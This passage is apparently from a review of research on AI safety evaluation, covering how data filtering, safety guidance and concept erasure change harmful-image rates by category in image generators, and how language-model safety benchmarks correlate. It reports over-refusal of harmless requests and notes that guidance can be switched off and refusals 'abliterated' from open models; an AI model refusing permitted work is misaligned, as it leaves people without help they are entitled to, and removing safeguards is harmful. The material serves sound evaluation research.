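The rise may be a side effect of better models. Asked for a self-harm scene, an early generator might produce a blurred or confused picture that a judge would label safe, while a newer one might draw exactly what the prompt describes. Friedrich and colleagues found some support for this when they fine-tuned their models (trained them further) on Alchemist, a set of about 3,300 attractive images that all four judges had labelled safe. The uncontaminated model's pooled harm rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, close to the rate of the model with 5% contamination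 before fine-tuning.

The other three models trained on about eight million pictures also got worse, by 4.4 to 6.0 points. Fine-tuning on safe pictures therefore removed part of the benefit of filtering, narrowing the gap between 0% and 9.6% contamination from 9.8 to 6.9 points. Friedrich and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their images more realistic, and that a judge flags such images more often. They give no category figures here either, so it isn't known whether fine-tuning raised nudity, self-harm or all categories together.

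Model size alone seems to matter little. A version with three times as many parameters had almost the same pooled rates, 16.3% without contamination and 19.7% with 1.2% contamination. If capability explains the trend, improvements in realism or in how closely images follow the prompt are more likely to be responsible.

Better models should also draw more convincing nudity, so growing capability doesn't easily explain why nudity stayed flat. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that developers filter sexual material out of their training data but do little to filter other harms. The two explanations are compatible, since growing capability could raise every category while filtering holds nudity down. Some developers may also never have intended to prevent all the harms in the test. A company that aims only to block illegal images can succeed at that and still do badly on a broad list of categories.

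### Filters aimed at sexual content

Uneven filtering dates back to Stable Diffusion, the first widely used open image generator, which was released in 2022 with a filter that blacked out images it classified as explicit. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (Stöckl, 2022) cites an earlier study, which found that the filter targeted sexual content but not violence or gore. Stöckl's own tests showed that the filter was unreliable even for sexual content and blacked out some harmless images for the prompt "system clock".

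The training data had the same bias. Stable Diffusion learned from collections of captioned web images published by LAION, a German non-profit. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) says that the creators of LAION-5B, the largest of these collections, reported labelling only pornographic or sexualised content. The first versions of Stable Diffusion used the data unfiltered, but the developers removed sexual images for version 2.0.

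Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) compared the versions before and after this change in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, a paper mainly about steering a generator away from harmful content while it produces an image. They ran each I2P prompt ten times through each version and counted an image as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it.

| Prompt category | Version 1.4 | Version 2.0 | Change (points) |
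|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 35% | 29% | −6 |
| Shocking images | 52% | 51% | −1 |
| Self-harm | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Violence | 43% | 44% | +1 |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 37% | +3 |
| Hate | 40% | 44% | +4 |
| Harassment | 34% | 40% | +6 |
| Overall | 39% | 40% | +1 |

In published results for a real release, a 6-point fall in the rate for sexual prompts offset a 6-point rise in the rate for harassment prompts, and the overall rate barely changed. The fall probably understates the filter's effect, because one of the classifiers detects many kinds of inappropriate content and could flag a sexual prompt's image for another reason. In a separate test that used prompts such as "Japanese body" for 50 countries, the share of nude images fell from 36% to 12%.

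Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder and a different training set, and Schramowski and colleagues describe it as essentially a different model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that removing sexual pictures caused the increase in hate and harassment. A better encoder could have made the model follow hateful prompts more closely. The hate prompts also came from a single search term, which supplied at most 250, so a few unusual prompts could noticeably change the rate.

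A later measurement casts more doubt on the rises. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) used the same prompts and two classifiers on 11 models, including four versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Version | Sexual prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 29% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 23% | 36% |
| 2.1 | 22% | 35% |

The rate for sexual prompts again fell by 6 points between versions 1.4 and 2.0, but the overall rate fell by 2 points instead of rising by 1. Sexual prompts make up at most about a fifth of the list, so their improvement explains only about 1.3 points of the overall drop. The rates for the other categories can therefore hardly have risen on average in this measurement, though Brack and colleagues do not report them separately. Sexual content became rarer after the filtering in both studies, but the results for the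 other categories differ.

Sexual content, too, depended on more than how strictly the data was filtered. Brack and colleagues note that the developers filtered the data more rigorously for version 2.0 than for version 2.1, yet version 2.1 had slightly lower rates on both measures.

Wu, Shen and colleagues tested a longer series of Stable Diffusion models, from version 1.5 through 2.1 to the larger XL. They generated 40,020 images from 1,334 prompts, most of them sexual. The average share of flagged images fell from 20.9% to 14.4% and then to 11.3%. The images were flagged by Stable Diffusion's own output filter, which reportedly does not cover violence and gore, so the falling average is mainly evidence about sexual content.

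To examine other harms, two of the researchers looked at images from 30 prompts that also covered violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. They found that each of these four categories stayed about equally unsafe across versions. For example, requests for a person with a "deformed and broken body" produced similar pictures each time, differing only in style and quality. Thirty prompts are too few to measure small changes, and because they make up only 2% of the full list, they would barely affect the average.

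### Hateful captions behind harmless pictures

An image filter can miss a hateful training example because the hate may be in the caption. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) audited the captions in two LAION collections with a program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language. In samples of several million captions, the program flagged a higher proportion in the larger collection, LAION-2B-en (0.344%), than in LAION-400M (0.298%). Early versions of Stable Diffusion used LAION-2B-en.

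LAION uses a classifier to score how likely each image is to be unsuitable for viewing at work, based only on the picture. Birhane and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.227 between this score and hateful language in the caption. About 6% of images above LAION's recommended threshold had captions that were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% of those below it. Since the great majority of images are below the threshold, filtering at that level would remove only about a third of the hateful captions. Some of the remaining captions described sexual violence against women but accompanied inoffensive pictures.

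Image generators learn from pictures and captions together, so hateful captions could teach a model to connect a group of people with an insult. Birhane and colleagues found that a filter for explicit images leaves most of the hateful text in the data. They did not train a generator to test the effect, so their audit does not show how much hateful imagery results from that text.

A Google model provides a partial counterexample. Hao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models*, tested an image generator whose developers had removed sexual and violent pictures from its training data as far as automatic labels allowed. They generated 40,904 images from 10,226 prompts, about half of them adversarial. On a scale from 0 to 1, 95% of the images scored below about 0.09 for sexual content, and even prompts written to produce violence rarely did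 so. A detector found no hate symbols, although the prompts named and described them, and a manual check of 100 images found none either.

The low score for violence fits the view that filtering a type of content out of the training data makes a model produce less of it. The absence of hate symbols is harder to interpret, because Hao and colleagues had no unfiltered version of the model for comparison. An image can also mock or degrade a group of people without containing a hate symbol.

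## Can reducing one harm increase another?

Developers can also reduce harmful images after training, either by steering a generator while it produces an image or by editing its parameters. These methods can target a single harm, so they test side effects more directly than comparing releases trained on different data. In one experiment, steering Stable Diffusion away from hate made it produce more nudity. In most of the other combinations researchers have tried, targeting one harm reduced others as well.

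### How safety guidance works

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, often 50, until a picture remains. At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image twice, once with the user's prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the two predictions gives the direction that leads towards the prompt, and the generator exaggerates it:

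ε̂ = ε(∅) + ω[ε(c) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(c) is the prediction with prompt c, ε(∅) is the prediction with no prompt, and ω sets how closely the picture follows the prompt.

Safety guidance adds a third prediction, for a text h made up of harmful words, and pushes the picture away from it. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write this as

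ε̂_safe = ε̂ − γ[ε(h) − ε(∅)]

In Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues introduced, the strength γ rises above zero only where the picture is moving towards the harmful words. SLD joins the 20 words in its standard list, which cover seven harm categories, into one text, so a single direction has to represent everything from hate to drug use.

SAFREE, a related method, acts mainly on the prompt. It removes the part of the prompt's numerical representation that overlaps with the harmful words.

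### Guidance against hate and its effect on nudity

*When Safety Collides* tested SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with harmful words that did not match the prompt. It used 500 sexual and 500 violent prompts. NudeNet, a nudity detector, checked the images from the sexual prompts, and Q16, a classifier for many kinds of inappropriate content, checked those from the violent ones. The last column below is the average of the two rates, weighted equally.

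| Guidance against | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% | 60.0% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% | 53.5% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% | 41.6% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% | 14.8% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% | 31.2% |

Guidance against hate raised the harmful rate on sexual prompts by 5.2 points and lowered it on violent prompts by 18.2 points. The pooled rate for the two categories would fall from 60.0% to 53.5%. It would rise only if sexual prompts made up more than 78% of the test.

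The increase on sexual prompts is 26 images out of 500, about 1.8 standard errors if we treat the two sets of images as independent samples. Chance alone would produce a change that large about 7% of the time. The experiment also had no hate prompts, so it doesn't show whether the guidance reduced hate.

The last row matters more in practice because developers normally use SLD with all seven categories. On sexual prompts, the harmful rate was 48.8% with all seven categories, compared with 3.2% when SLD guided against sexual content alone.

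### Why the directions conflict

*When Safety Collides* offers two explanations, and both concern the directions in which guidance pushes. Write g for the direction of a category, that is, the prediction with its harmful words minus the prediction with no prompt. Pushing the picture away from hate with strength γ moves it along the sexual direction by

−γ(g_hate · g_sexual)

If the directions for hate and sexual content point roughly the same way, their dot product is positive, and guidance against hate also reduces sexual content. If they are at right angles, the dot product is zero, and sexual content doesn't change. If they point opposite ways, the dot product is negative, and guidance against hate increases sexual content. The same guidance could therefore reduce one harm, such as violence, while increasing another, such as nudity.

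*When Safety Collides* calculated each category's direction at several steps of image generation and plotted the directions in three dimensions. Some overlapped and others were opposed, and these relationships changed as the image formed. The real directions have thousands of dimensions, so the angles in the plot are only a rough guide.

The other explanation is that directions weaken each other when guidance combines them. Suppose the guidance is the average of two equally long directions at an angle θ. The push along either direction is then (1 + cos θ)/2 times as strong as it would be if that direction were used alone. It is half as strong at 90 degrees, a quarter as strong at 120 degrees, and zero when the directions are opposite. SLD combines words in a text instead of averaging directions, so the real effect is less regular.

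*When Safety Collides* measures the weakening by comparing the combined direction with each category's own. Its formula simplifies to the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. On sexual prompts, the cosine for the sexual direction was notably low, meaning that the combined guidance kept little of that direction. This is consistent with the rise from 3.2% to 48.8%.

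### Choosing one category at each step

The proposed remedy applies SLD against one harm category at a time instead of combining them. At each step, the method calculates all seven harmful directions and selects the category whose direction is closest to that of the prompt, so the category can change from one step to the next. *When Safety Collides* tested this method on four lists of harmful prompts.

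| Prompt list | No guidance | SLD, all categories | SLD, one category per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 42.2% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| T2VSafetyBench | 58.3% | 25.2% | 9.8% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3% | 15.7% | 9.8% |
| CoProV2 | 28.2% | 7.1% | 3.9% |

On I2P, the harm rate was lower than with ordinary SLD in all seven categories. The relative reduction was 61% for sexual content but only 1% for harassment. If the combined guidance had weakened the sexual direction most, the remedy should reduce sexual content most.

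Replacing SLD's harmful words with synonyms achieves much of the same improvement. It lowered ordinary SLD's rate on T2VSafetyBench from 25.2% to 14.8%, compared with 10.6% for the remedy. The remedy takes 10.3 seconds per image instead of 4.0 because the model has to make a separate prediction for each category at every step. When applied to SAFREE, the remedy adds almost no time but lowers the rates by only 1 to 7 points.

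A language model can instead read the prompt and choose the category once, before generation starts, which takes less computation. With GPT-4o making the choice, the harm rate on T2VSafetyBench fell to 12.3%, but on Unsafe Diffusion it was 20.1%, worse than with ordinary SLD. *When Safety Collides* attributes this to misclassified prompts and to the fact that the right category can change during generation.

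### How often guidance backfires

The researchers repeated the hate experiment in four other setups. Guidance against hate raised the rate on sexual prompts by 5.5 points when the harmful words were just the category names, and by 5.4 points with SAFREE. The increase was only 0.2 points with a more detailed list that added words such as "racism" and "homophobia". On Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model with a different architecture, the rate fell by 0.8 points.

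Across the five setups, *When Safety Collides* reports 30 results in which the guidance targeted a single category other than the one in the prompt. The harmful rate fell in 24 of them. Only three of the six increases were larger than 2 points, and all three came from guidance against hate on sexual prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. On violent prompts, guidance against the wrong category always lowered the harmful rate, by 12 to 34 points. Almost all the evidence that guidance can raise a harm above its unguided rate therefore comes from one pair of categories in one model, although the paper calls harmful conflicts systematic.

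The evidence that combined guidance is weaker is more consistent. In all five setups, guidance against all seven categories left a higher harm rate than guidance against the matching category alone, on both sexual and violent prompts. Combined guidance still left a lower rate than no guidance in every case.

Even this may not hold for other harms. Kil and colleagues tested SLD on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 60 prompts from each of the seven I2P categories. They counted an image as acceptable if it was still relevant to the prompt and showed the harm only partly or not at all.

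| Prompt category | SLD, matching category | SLD, all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 86.7% | 78.3% |
| Violence | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Illegal activity | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| Hate | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Harassment | 18.3% | 36.7% |
| Shocking images | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| Self-harm | 5.0% | 23.3% |

Combining the categories slightly reduced the share of acceptable images for sexual and violent prompts, the only two types in the earlier experiments. With 60 prompts each, these drops could be due to chance. The share rose by 17 to 18 percentage points for harassment, shocking images and self-harm, possibly because a few words about self-harm cover too little of what a self-harm prompt can produce, and words about blood and suffering cover some of the rest. Ruined images also count as failures here, which may partly explain the very low 5.0%.

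### Methods that edit the model

People who run an open model on their own computers can switch guidance off with a small change to the code. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes guidance as unsuitable for open-source releases. The alternative is concept removal, which changes the model itself. ESD trains the model further so that it steers away from a concept. UCE rewrites the layers that connect the text to the image, so that a word like "nudity" has the same effect as an empty prompt.

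*ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen safety methods on the full I2P list, with five images per prompt. The paper's own method, also called ShieldCLIP, retrains the text encoder to place harmful descriptions close to harmless ones. The table gives the rates of harmful images for three of the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL.

| Category | 1.4, original | 1.4, ESD | 1.4, UCE | 1.4, ShieldCLIP | SDXL, original | SDXL, UCE | SDXL, ShieldCLIP |
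|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40.5% | 39.1% | 32.1% | 4.5% | 41.0% | 40.4% | 4.9% |
| Harassment | 32.4% | 32.3% | 25.2% | 4.0% | 30.6% | 37.6% | 6.0% |
| Violence | 42.0% | 43.1% | 27.8% | 4.1% | 35.7% | 42.9% | 5.0% |
| Self-harm | 40.0% | 40.2% | 18.6% | 3.0% | 38.5% | 38.0% | 4.4% |
| Sexual content | 24.1% | 21.5% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 17.1% | 34.1% | 1.7% |
| Shocking images | 50.8% | 48.1% | 30.5% | 4.4% | 45.3% | 40.7% | 6.4% |
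| Illegal activity | 36.7% | 34.6% | 20.6% | 3.1% | 34.4% | 40.3% | 4.6% |
| All images | 38.1% | 37.0% | 24.3% | 3.5% | 33.6% | 38.8% | 4.6% |

Poppi and colleagues tested 20 combinations of a method and a generator on this list. All seven harm rates fell in 16 of them, and in another, six fell and one stayed the same. The other three raised at least one rate. ESD did so on both generators, but by little more than a point. UCE lowered all seven rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but on SDXL it doubled the rate for sexual content while reducing the rate for shocking images by 4.6 points.

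The same study has a clearer example of a pooled rate hiding increases. Poppi and colleagues also wrote a prompt list, ViSUv2, and ran it on SDXL with Embedding Sanitizer, a method that cleans up the prompt's numerical representation. The pooled rate fell from 33.4% to 31.2%, but the rate rose from 31.2% to 39.3% for self-harm, from 18.7% to 29.0% for harassment and from 10.0% to 26.0% for shocking images. With equal weights for the seven categories, the average would have risen from 28.3% to 31.0%. The increase for shocking images may be exaggerated, because the starting rate of 10.0% is suspiciously low for the category that had the highest rate on I2P.

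Results for one method can also differ between studies. When Kil and colleagues used UCE to remove all seven categories from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average share of acceptable images barely changed, from 35.0% to 35.2%. The share rose by 17 percentage points for violence and 12 for sexual content, and fell by 10 for self-harm, 8 for harassment, 7 for illegal activity and 5 for hate. With 60 prompts per category, none of these changes reaches two standard errors, so the apparent near-perfect cancellation could be due to chance.

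Poppi and colleagues used the same method and generator and found that UCE more than halved the self-harm rate. Kil and colleagues chose the prompts that Q16 rated most toxic, and these may be harder to make safe. They also found that NudeNet and Q16, the classifiers Poppi and colleagues used, often label ruined images safe. Some of the apparent safety gains from concept removal may therefore come from images that no longer show anything recognisable.

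Kil and colleagues' method handles several harms by dividing the image into regions and steering each one away from a specific harm and towards a harmless counterpart, for example from "naked body" to "clothed person". On average, 73.6% of images were acceptable when the method targeted each category separately, and 73.1% when it targeted all seven at once. The drop in the average is negligible, as they say, but the share of acceptable images fell by 10.0 points for sexual content and rose by 18.3 points for illegal activity. In all seven categories, the share was still at least 20 points higher than with the original model.

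In *Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), all four methods also lowered all seven I2P rates on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and FLUX, a more recent generator. The paper's method, also called Uni-AdaVD, finds the direction of each harmful concept and deletes the part of the prompt's representation that lies along it. Two opposed directions can't weaken each other in this process, because they lie on the same line and the method deletes the whole line. Deletion alone doesn't guarantee that conflicts are avoided, since SAFREE also works this way and still had them. The main text doesn't specify whether one run removed all seven categories, so the results are stronger evidence that each harm can be reduced than that all seven can be reduced together.

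The reductions were uneven even where nothing got worse. On FLUX, Uni-AdaVD cut the rate of sexual content by 57% and of shocking images by 21%. Chen and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested 13 methods on nudity, violence and horror. With adversarial prompts, a method called SalUn removed 74% of the nudity, 54% of the violence and 34% of the horror. Chen and colleagues suggest that horror is harder to remove because it depends more on mood and symbolism than on any particular object. They also describe guidance as more consistent across the three themes than editing. On the adversarial prompts, however, the simplest form of guidance removed 51% of the violence and only 6% of the nudity.

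### Side effects of bias training in language models

The same problem can occur in language models, as in the gender training by Paraschou and colleagues described earlier. They turned each of 3,847 BBQ questions into two pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer. They then trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other.

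In all three models, overall accuracy rose for every attribute that the training had not covered, so a pooled analysis would show no harmful side effects. On the ambiguous questions, however, accuracy fell for more than just physical appearance. The table gives the changes on these questions in percentage points.

| Attribute | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |
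| Sexual orientation | −0.2 | −5.6 | −2.1 |
| Disability | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Race and ethnicity | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |

The losses for physical appearance are statistically significant in all three models, while those for sexual orientation and disability are significant only in Llama. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by about 3 to 4 points in each model, so looking at those questions separately doesn't reveal the losses unless the results are also split by attribute.

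One explanation is that the training made the models more likely to name a person instead of answering "unknown". That would raise accuracy on questions that contain enough information to answer and lower it on ambiguous ones. On questions about physical appearance, Llama's accuracy rose by 20.3 points when the question was clear and fell by 14.3 points when it was ambiguous. But the same model improved on ambiguous questions about race, so a general shift towards definite answers can't be the whole explanation.

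A model that answers an ambiguous question wrongly may name the person whom the stereotype does not fit, so accuracy alone can't distinguish prejudiced errors from other errors. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested on questions in nearly the same format, which makes it hard to tell what the models learned about bias from what they learned about the test. A control model trained on neutral questions in that format would help separate these effects.

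These side effects are well known in simpler systems. Paraschou and colleagues cite a study of classifiers in which improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in 57.5% of cases on average, and in up to 88.3%. Another study they cite found that the side effects depended most on how the attributes were correlated. The explanation for image generators is similar, in that the effect of reducing one harm on another depends on whether the directions of the two harms agree or conflict.

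### When a trade-off is likely

Trade-offs are most likely when an intervention targets one harm without constraining the others, as with guidance against hate or training on gender alone. They are less likely when a method covers all the harms but handles each one separately. ShieldCLIP's training data spans 28 categories of harm, and Kil and colleagues' method assigns each part of the image to a single harm. Both methods improved results in every I2P category.

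Whether reducing one harm increases another seems to depend on the generator as much as on the harms. Guidance against hate increased nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.5 but not in Stable Diffusion 3, and UCE reduced sexual content in one generator and doubled it in another. A developer who moves a safety method to a new model therefore has to test every category again, including those the method doesn't target.

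In the I2P results of Poppi and colleagues, every method that at least halved the pooled rate lowered the rate in all seven categories, and the increases occurred where the pooled rate had risen or barely changed. This is partly arithmetic. Because category rates can't be negative, a category with weight wₖ can have a rate of at most R/wₖ, where R is the pooled rate. With ShieldCLIP's pooled rate of 3.5% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a category with a seventh of the prompts could not exceed 24.5%, but one with only 3% of the prompts could still reach 100%.

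## Do safety scores in different categories rise and fall together?

Most of the methods that reduced one harm in image generators also reduced others, so a single trait might explain scores in all the categories. If models differed only in a general tendency to avoid harm, an overall score would hide little, and a developer could predict a model's hate score from its fraud score. Several research groups tested this idea on language models in 2026. Most of their data are inconsistent with a single trait, although models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others.

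### One trait or several

Suppose two models each receive ten requests about fraud and ten about hate. Model A refuses nine of the fraud requests and five of the hate requests, while model B refuses five of the fraud requests and nine of the hate requests. Both refuse 14 of 20, so they have the same overall score despite their opposite profiles.

A model's uneven scores across categories are not enough to show separate traits, because some categories are harder for nearly every model, as privacy and impersonation were in the tests by Contreras. The example suggests separate traits because A does worse in one category and B does worse in the other.

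Item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, makes this precise. It gives the probability that a model passes a test item (here, a prompt) as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the strength of the model's trait, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. With a = 1, a model one unit above an item's difficulty passes 73% of the time, and a model one unit below it passes 27% of the time. If there is only one trait and a is positive, the model with the higher θ is more likely to pass every item. Model A could then be better than B on both fraud and hate, but it could not be better on one and worse on the other, except by chance. If many models show such crossings, each model needs more than one θ.

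Factor analysis starts instead from the correlations between test scores, which run from −1 to 1. If a single factor explains all these correlations, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test correlates with the factor. For example, loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72. If no set of loadings approximately reproduces all the observed correlations, the analyst adds another factor.

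### Eight benchmarks and at least two traits

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts in total. They estimated each model's θ on each benchmark and ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid score for every prompt. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69% and three 77%. They use three factors to describe the results, but the statistical criteria disagree about the third, so they conclude firmly only that there are at least two.

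The first factor is called refusal strictness. Scores on HarmBench and a similar test, SORRY-Bench, have a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively, at −0.67 to −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that refuse more of the dangerous requests therefore tend to refuse more of the harmless ones.

The second factor, truthfulness, has almost no correlation with strictness (0.01). It mainly reflects scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests.

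The third factor, contextual harm, is based on AdvBench and Health-ORSC. These are the only two benchmarks scored by string matching, which searches each reply for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then checked which benchmarks can sensibly be combined. The last column below shows how well 25 selected prompts reproduce the ranking of models on the full combined score, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

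| Combined score | Average correlation between its parts | Ranking recovered from 25 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard as published | −0.18 | 0.79 |

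These results support combining several tests of refusal, but not averaging all eight benchmarks, because a model's score on one benchmark usually predicts very little about its score on another. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard produces the most coherent score in the table, but that score measures strictness and rises when a model refuses harmless requests, so it is a poor target for developers to maximise.

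The link between refusing harmless requests and refusing harmful ones also depends on the models and prompts. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.032) between how often models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.80% of harmless requests and complied with 0.16% of harmful ones, while the rates for Airavata, a model built for Hindi, were 40.70% and 11.70%.

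Item response theory is popular partly because it shortens tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) cut the number of prompts about a hundredfold on some benchmarks by choosing each prompt based on the model's earlier answers. Ten prompts may be enough to estimate a total score, but they are far too few to show that one of seven harm categories has got worse.

### What HarmBench measures

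The harmful-request benchmarks each mix many kinds of harm, so correlations between them don't show whether safety scores for harassment and cybercrime, for example, rise and fall together. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines results within one of these benchmarks, HarmBench. It uses HELM Safety's published results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts: 199 direct requests, 99 requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. A response counts as a pass only if both judge models gave it a perfect score.

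The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted statistical models with different numbers of traits to the rest, and used them to predict the hidden responses. They measured error by log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the statistical model assigned to the actual outcome. The best model with one trait scored 0.322. A model with a separate trait for each of the three kinds of prompt scored 0.258, and one with a trait for each of HarmBench's seven harm categories scored 0.255. This means the typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from 72% with one trait to 77% with three or seven.

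The three-trait version came out ahead in all five random splits of the data. Seven traits do about as well as three, so the results reject a single trait but don't establish how many there are. Stewart and colleagues also report a one-trait version that scored only 0.470. It probably suffered from a fitting problem, because even on the data used to fit it, it did worse than a simpler version that it contains as a special case.

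Copyright is the clearest exception to the idea that one trait underlies safety scores across categories. The traits for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but copyright correlates at only 0.451 with the direct trait and 0.603 with the contextual one. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text during training. Refusing to help with a weapon, by contrast, depends on recognising that the request is harmful.

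Without the copyright prompts, separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions in every split, but only slightly, from 0.293 to 0.278. Correlations among the six remaining harm categories are mostly between 0.65 and 0.85. A shared tendency to refuse therefore seems to explain much of how models handle ordinary harmful requests.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) goes further and describes safety as one-dimensional. It analysed responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, and found one factor about seven times as strong as the next. It concludes that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism, though it predicts that gaps will remain for specific harms. This finding is consistent with the HarmBench results if copyright is excluded, and with the eight-benchmark study, which also covered truthfulness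 and harmless requests.

Even when two traits are strongly correlated, individual models can differ a lot from the overall pattern. At a correlation of 0.785, knowing a model's trait for direct requests narrows the likely range of its trait for contextual requests by only about 38%, since √(1 − 0.785²) is about 0.62.

Models with equal totals can also differ systematically by developer. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal and still found 13 prompts on which the two groups differed by more than chance would explain. When they matched the models separately on direct, contextual and copyright prompts, only one such prompt remained. This suggests the two companies' models reach similar totals with different mixes of refusals across the three prompt types. However, the pool contained only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and matching on narrower scores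 can hide real differences between developers.

These findings matter for HELM Safety because most of its information about refusal comes from HarmBench. HELM Safety's other three sets of harmful requests, including the harmful part of XSTest, are saturated, with average pass rates between 92% and 94%, compared with 67% for HarmBench. A quarter of HarmBench consists of copyright prompts, so a model that improved by 20 points on those alone would gain 5 points on HarmBench. It would then appear better at refusing harmful requests on the leaderboard, even though it had mainly stopped reciting lyrics and book passages.

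### When benchmarks share a category name

Comparing category scores from different benchmarks assumes that a category such as "hate" means the same thing in each. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, using five benchmarks whose categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They ran 13 open models on each benchmark's prompts and scored every response with all five benchmarks' scorers, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Each scorer includes a judge model, its instructions and the threshold for calling a response unsafe.

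The choice of scorer can greatly change the measured unsafe rate. On ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of responses unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer labelled about 12% of the same responses unsafe. Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 points against 9.9), but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

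For each category, they then compared two correlations between model rankings. The first is between different benchmarks' results for that category. The second is between that category and the others within the same benchmark. If a category name means the same thing across benchmarks, the first correlation should be higher.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
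|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Different benchmarks' safety rankings of models agree fairly well on fraud, adult content, physical harm and malware, but poorly on hate, political campaigning and privacy, where a model's rank depends more on the benchmark than on the category. With 13 models, differences of 0.03 or less between the two columns mean little, but the gaps in the last three rows are more than ten times as large. Many of the disputed responses discussed a sensitive topic without giving usable instructions, and the scorers used different thresholds for what counted as harmful.

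The right-hand column shows that categories within a benchmark rank the models similarly, but this doesn't necessarily mean that safety is a single trait. Three of the 13 models were "abliterated", meaning that someone had deliberately removed their tendency to refuse. These models do badly in almost every category, which raises all the correlations. The order of the models in the middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the prompts and scorer.

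### Six models with and without scaffolds

Products often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, adds reasoning steps or has a second copy of the model criticise the answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and in three scaffolds, collecting 62,808 responses across four benchmarks. These covered social bias, truthfulness, the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them.

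Gringras estimated how reliably a combined score would rank the models, using the coefficient

G = V / (V + E)

where V is the variance due to consistent differences between models and E is the variance due to changes in their order, mainly from one benchmark to another. A value of 1 means that every benchmark gives the same ranking, and 0 means that there are no consistent differences at all. The estimate was 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752.

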